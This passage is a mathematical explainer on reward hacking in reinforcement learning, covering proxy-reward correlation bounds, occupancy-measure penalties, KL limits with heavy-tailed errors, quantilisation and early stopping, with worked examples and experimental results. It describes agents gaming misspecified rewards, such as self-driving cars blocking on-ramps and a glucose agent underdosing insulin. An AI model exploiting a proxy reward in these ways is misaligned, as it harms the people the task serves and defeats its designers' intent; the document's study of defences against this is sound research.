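Staying close to a known policy can limit the loss, but the guarantees compare the trained policy with the reference policy, not with the best one. They give a lower bound on the improvement, $\rho_r(\hat\pi)-\rho_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The trained policy's loss is the reference policy's loss minus this improvement. If the reference policy loses 0.3 per step and training provably gains at least 0.1, the trained policy loses at most 0.2. Designers who already have an acceptable policy, such as a human's, may care most about a guarantee that the trained policy will be no worse.

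### Rewards that correlate under the reference policy

Designers usually choose a reward because it tracks what they want across the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few self-driving cars that are meant to shorten everyone's commute. The cars are rewarded for the average speed of traffic, since faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. But the trained cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

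Laidlaw and colleagues require $r$ and $\hat r$ to have a positive correlation $c$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\hat r$ has a lower true return than the reference. Let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues states that, for any policy $\pi$ that visits only pairs the reference also visits,

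$$\frac{\rho_r(\pi)-\rho_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r}\;\ge\;\frac1c\left[\frac{\rho_{\hat r}(\pi)-\rho_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat r}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right].$$

To prove it, subtract from each reward its average under the reference and divide by its standard deviation. Call the results $z$ and $\hat z$. Under the reference, both have mean 0 and variance 1, so $\hat z-cz$ has mean 0 and variance $1-2c^2+c^2=1-c^2$. This is the part of the perturbed reward that the true reward doesn't explain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ to $\mu_\pi$ can raise its average by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So

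$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\big[\hat z(s,a)-c\,z(s,a)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},$$

and rearranging gives the theorem. Laidlaw and colleagues use discounted returns per step, but the proof needs only linearity in the occupancy measure, so it also holds for average return.

With $c=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and a gain of 1 standard deviation in perturbed return, the guaranteed true gain is $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. No policy with $\chi^2=1$ can get a better guarantee at this correlation, because the perturbed return can't rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. In general, the guaranteed gain is at most

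$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-c^2}}{c}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The factor in front falls from 0.5 at $c=0.8$ to 0.1 at $c=0.2$, so a weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, despite the $1/c$ in the theorem.

In the two-state example with the bonus for staying in B, a reference policy that chooses at random between staying and switching has an average return of 0.45, and the correlation is 0.975. An agent that stays in B has $\chi^2=3$. The theorem guarantees it a true gain of at least 0.33, and its actual gain is 0.35. This agent is not hacking its reward by the definition above, but its average return is 0.2 lower than the best policy's.

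### Training on the lower bound

The theorem suggests maximising

$$\rho_{\hat r}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad\lambda=\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so an exact optimiser scores at least as high as the reference. The theorem then implies that its true return is also at least as high. In the two-state example, the penalised agent spends about 61% of its time in B and 39% in A, and switches so rarely that switching barely lowers its return. Its true average return is 0.88, compared with 0.8 for the agent without a penalty.

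The penalty also prevents the failure in the three-state example, where an agent with a reward of 5 in the instrumental state stays there forever. If the reference policy keeps going round the cycle, staying in the instrumental state raises the perturbed return by 0.40 standard deviations but incurs a penalty of 0.60, so the agent doesn't stay. For a policy that does stay, the bound is a fall of 1.97, which is almost exactly the fall that occurs without the penalty.

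The lower bound can also be too conservative to guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, some problems have a policy that improves on the reference under both rewards, but the bound is never positive. For $c=0.5$, their construction has three equally common outcomes under the reference. The true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and the perturbed rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The agent can replace the second outcome with the first but can't affect the third. Always doing so improves both returns, but the penalty is about 1.7 times the gain in perturbed return. The penalised agent therefore keeps the reference policy and misses a gain of 0.67 in true return.

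Setting $\lambda$ requires knowing how the optimised reward correlates with the true reward, which designers may not have. For a learned reward, they can estimate the correlation from test error. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation is at least $1-e$ if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $e$ of the true reward's variance. Tightening the last step of their proof raises this bound to $\sqrt{1-e}$, so an error of 36% of the variance still implies a correlation of at least 0.8.

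### Why penalising actions alone is not enough

The usual KL penalty in language-model training compares only the action probabilities of the trained policy and the known policy. In longer tasks, a small change in those probabilities can greatly change how often the agent visits each state.

Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a four-state example. When $c=0.8$, the reference policy spends 45% of its time in each of two states that the agent can't leave and where the rewards agree. It spends 5% in each of the other two states, C and D. The true reward is 1 in C and −1 in D, and the perturbed reward is the reverse. The agent can move from C to D but can't return. When $\gamma=0.99$, the reference policy makes this move on 1% of its steps in C.

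A policy that makes the move on 2% of steps acts almost identically to the reference, with an average KL divergence of about 0.0001 between their actions. But the time spent in C falls from 5% to 3.3%, which lowers the true return by 0.033 and raises the perturbed return by the same amount. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the move becomes correspondingly rarer, the divergence tends to zero while the change in return stays about the same. For any weight the designers choose, the worse policy scores higher than the reference in some version of this problem. The theorem covers every f-divergence between actions, including KL and $\chi^2$.

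A penalty on occupancy measures does notice the change. In the example, $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$ is 0.063, which outweighs the gain of 0.033 in perturbed return.

The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model writes one response to each prompt, because the response doesn't affect the next prompt. The KL versions are also the same if each word counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of words leads to any given text. They can differ when the environment responds at random or several sequences of actions lead to the same state, as may happen in long conversations or when a model uses tools.

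### What happened in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a simulator of diabetes patients, a language model and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the perturbed reward correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on it without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the reference policy's. They trained each combination of penalty and weight with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best weight (traffic and glucose figures are in thousands).

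| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | – |
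| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In glucose monitoring, the perturbed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its action probabilities, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising divergence from the reference policy's action probabilities didn't improve on that policy, while penalising divergence from its occupancy closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. In pandemic mitigation, most of the possible gain was not achieved even with the occupancy penalty.

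The evidence that $\chi^2$ works better than KL is weaker. For the language model, the difference between them was 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds under KL. In pandemic mitigation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited. In addition, the "true" reward for the language model came from a larger reward model, not human judgement.

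These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because picking the best weight requires access to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also approximated the occupancy penalties, by training a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference's and estimating the divergence from its output. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the trained agents.

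### What a KL limit guarantees

A limit on KL divergence can also protect against reward errors, if very large errors are rare enough. Let $D$ be the KL divergence of $\mu_\pi$ from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The formula for the best score under a KL penalty, $F$, applies to any set of options, so we can treat each state-action pair as an option and $\delta$ as its reward. No policy scores higher than the best, so for every $\tau>0$

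$$\rho_\delta(\pi)-\tau D\;\le\;\tau\log\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{\delta(s,a)/\tau}.$$

The errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if, for every $t$,

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{t[\delta(s,a)-\rho_\delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})]}\;\le\;e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}.$$

Roughly, this means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting $t=1/\tau$ and combining the two inequalities gives

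$$\rho_\delta(\pi)-\rho_\delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\tau D+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\tau=\sigma/\sqrt{2D}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Therefore

$$\rho_r(\pi)-\rho_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\rho_{\hat r}(\pi)-\rho_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $D=2$, a gain of more than 0.2 in perturbed return guarantees that the true return also improves. The bound can't be reduced in general, because shifting the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ by $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ produces a KL divergence of exactly $D$.

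A small measured error doesn't guarantee a small $\sigma$. In the earlier example of a learned reward that is wrong by 1 at one pair in a million, the standard deviation of the error is 0.001, but the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the definition is 0.19. An agent that stays at that pair has $D=13.8$, so the bound is $0.19\times\sqrt{27.6}=1.0$, which is correct. Using the standard deviation as $\sigma$ would give an incorrect bound of 0.005.

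### Heavy-tailed errors

No finite $\sigma$ exists if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that for every $t>0$ the probability of an error above $x$ eventually exceeds $e^{-tx}$ as $x$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit then does not bound the average error. If a reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$ some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\varepsilon$.

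The proof moves a little probability onto extremely large values. Pick a threshold $x$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $b/x$, for some constant $b$. The mean rises by about $b$ or more, because the agent collects at least $x$ on a fraction $b/x$ of occasions. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac bx\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\delta>x)}.$$

For heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $x$, so this tends to zero as $x$ increases.

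Suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x\ge1$. There are many ways to raise the average error by 15:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 15 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

If the probability were $e^{-x}$ instead, moving probability in this way would produce a KL divergence of about 15 at high thresholds.

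Here, the $\chi^2$ divergence rises as KL falls. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, so by Cauchy–Schwarz any policy that raises their average by 15 must have a $\chi^2$ divergence of at least 300. A limit on $\chi^2$ therefore bounds how much a policy can raise the average error, even when the errors are heavy-tailed, as long as their variance is finite.

"Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, not that it does great harm. The KL bound also applies to the true reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, their $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 from the reference can change the true return by at most 0.012 in either direction. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the perturbed return can grow without limit while the true return stays close to the reference's. But if the true reward can be extremely negative on rare occasions, a small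 KL divergence doesn't rule out great harm.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, which add one word at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. They note that the theorem's policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so whether training produces them depends on how it is done. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but clipping the reward to bound it can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded with clipped profits is penalised no more for a huge loss than for one at the clipping limit.

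They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger with about 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts from a language model were roughly normally distributed. An automated search found some high-scoring inputs, but they were far too improbable to exploit with a small KL divergence. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the space of texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

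### What independence adds

The optimistic result in Kwa and colleagues assumes that the errors are independent of the true reward, while the result about heavy tails does not. It concerns a language model whose true reward has no upper limit. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty becomes weaker.

The factor $e^{\hat r/\tau}$ in the Gibbs policy is the product of $e^{r/\tau}$ and $e^{\delta/\tau}$. If $r$ and $\delta$ are independent under the known policy, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards. The agent also favours actions with high error, but the average true reward rises as much as it would without the error.

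Errors that average zero at every level of true reward are not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true rewards are normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and the rest have no error. If the agent picks at random among responses whose perturbed reward exceeds a high threshold, almost all of its picks are mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward tends to 1, although better responses exist. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses near the top of the noisy range need a smaller error to pass, so they eventually dominate.)

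Real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising small reward models too much lowered the true reward, and think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

Independence between the error and the true reward doesn't help when the error has much heavier tails. Under slightly stronger conditions, Kwa and colleagues prove that as the score threshold for picking responses rises, the average true reward of the picked responses approaches the reference policy's average. This happens because a high score is nearly always due to a large error, and an independent error is unrelated to quality.

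### Sampling from the best fraction

Quantilising, the earlier protection against corrupt reward signals, also limits harm here without any assumption about tails. The abstract in *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilising agent ranks a reference policy's choices by perturbed reward and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their reference probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines this formally, with options that tie at the cut-off sharing the remaining probability in the same proportions.

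Suppose the true reward equals the perturbed reward minus a cost that is never negative, so that $\delta$ is this cost. The agent raises no option's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$. Its expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_a\pi_q(a)\,\delta(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\delta(a).$$

If the reference policy has an average cost of 0.001, an agent that samples from the best 1% of that policy's options has an average cost of at most 0.1. The agent's average cost equals 0.1 when all the options with a nonzero cost are in that 1%.

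*When to use quantilization* points out that quantilising gives the best lower bound on the true reward in this setting, where the perturbed reward leaves out only costs. Suppose an opponent can put the cost on any option, as long as the reference policy's average cost stays within some limit. The opponent puts it on the option whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. An agent that keeps this factor to at most $1/q$ collects the most perturbed reward by quantilising, which multiplies the reference probabilities of the options with the highest perturbed reward by $1/q$ until the total probability reaches 1.

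Sampling from the top 1% gives $\chi^2=99$ and a KL divergence of 4.6. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 0.1, the average error can rise by at most 0.99 under the $\chi^2$ bound and 0.30 under the KL bound. The actual rise is 0.27 in the worst case, where the ranking depends only on the errors.

In a longer task, the agent has to sample a whole sequence of actions at the start. If it instead samples from the top half of actions at each of ten steps, it can make some sequences up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as under the reference policy, and the expected cost can grow by the same factor.

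The guarantee also depends on the reference being safe on average. If the reference causes a disaster worth −1,000,000 once in a billion choices, this lowers its average reward by 0.001. Sampling from the top 1% can make the disaster a hundred times as likely.

### Stopping before the true return falls

Stopping training early also keeps the agent near its starting policy. Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on the geometry of occupancy measures. If an agent starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the perturbed return fastest, it first moves parallel to the part of $\hat r$ that affects the ranking of policies. The true return also rises if this part is at an angle below 90 degrees to the corresponding part of the true reward. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along the face. The new direction still raises the perturbed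 return but may lower the true return.

Each turn makes the angle between the agent's direction and $\hat r$ larger, so later steps are riskier. Suppose designers know that the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of $\hat r$. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues says when a step from policy $\pi_A$ to policy $\pi_B$ could be harmful. Some reward within that angle ranks $\pi_A$ above $\pi_B$ if and only if

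$$\frac{\rho_{\hat r}(\pi_B)-\rho_{\hat r}(\pi_A)}{\|\mu_{\pi_B}-\mu_{\pi_A}\|}\;<\;\sin(\theta)\,\|M\hat r\|,$$

where $M$ removes the part of the reward that has no effect on the ranking. Their version uses discounted returns, but the proof needs only linearity.

The left side of the inequality, divided by $\|M\hat r\|$, is the cosine of the angle between the step and $\hat r$. A step lowers the true return only if it makes an angle of more than $90^\circ$ with the true reward. Since the true reward is within $\theta$ of $\hat r$, such a step must make an angle of more than $90^\circ-\theta$ with $\hat r$, which is equivalent to the inequality. Conversely, if the inequality holds, turning $\hat r$ away from the step by $\theta$ gives a reward under which the step lowers the return.

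The rule is to stop at the first policy whose next step satisfies the inequality. If the steps raise the perturbed return by less and less per unit of distance, this policy has the best worst-case true return of any policy in the training run. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the inequality in its loop condition the wrong way round.)

In the two-state example with the bonus, the angle between the rewards is 12.8 degrees. An agent that starts with random choices first learns to stop switching and reaches a policy that stays in B 52% of the time and in A 48%, where its true return is 0.895. The next step, towards B, raises the perturbed return by 0.07 per unit of distance, which is below the threshold of 0.23, so the agent stops. Without the rule, it would have continued to B and its true return would have fallen to 0.8.

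Suppose the perturbed reward is exactly right, but the designers still allow for an angle of 12.8 degrees. The agent stops at a true return of 0.911, although further training would have raised the return to 1.0.

Karwowski and colleagues measured both effects in gridworlds, randomly generated MDPs and tree-shaped problems. They drew pairs of rewards at random, mixed them to get perturbed rewards at various angles, and trained agents while gradually reducing an entropy bonus or a similar source of randomness. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That share depends on how they generated the problems, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real systems.

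The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the true reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The average loss was lowest in the random MDPs, where half the runs lost almost nothing, and highest in a gridworld with a cliff. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. In some runs, stopping early increased the final true reward because it avoided a larger fall.

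Designers rarely know the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from occasional expert judgements of the true reward. An overestimate makes the agent stop sooner than it needs to, while an underestimate can let it lose as much as it would have without the rule.
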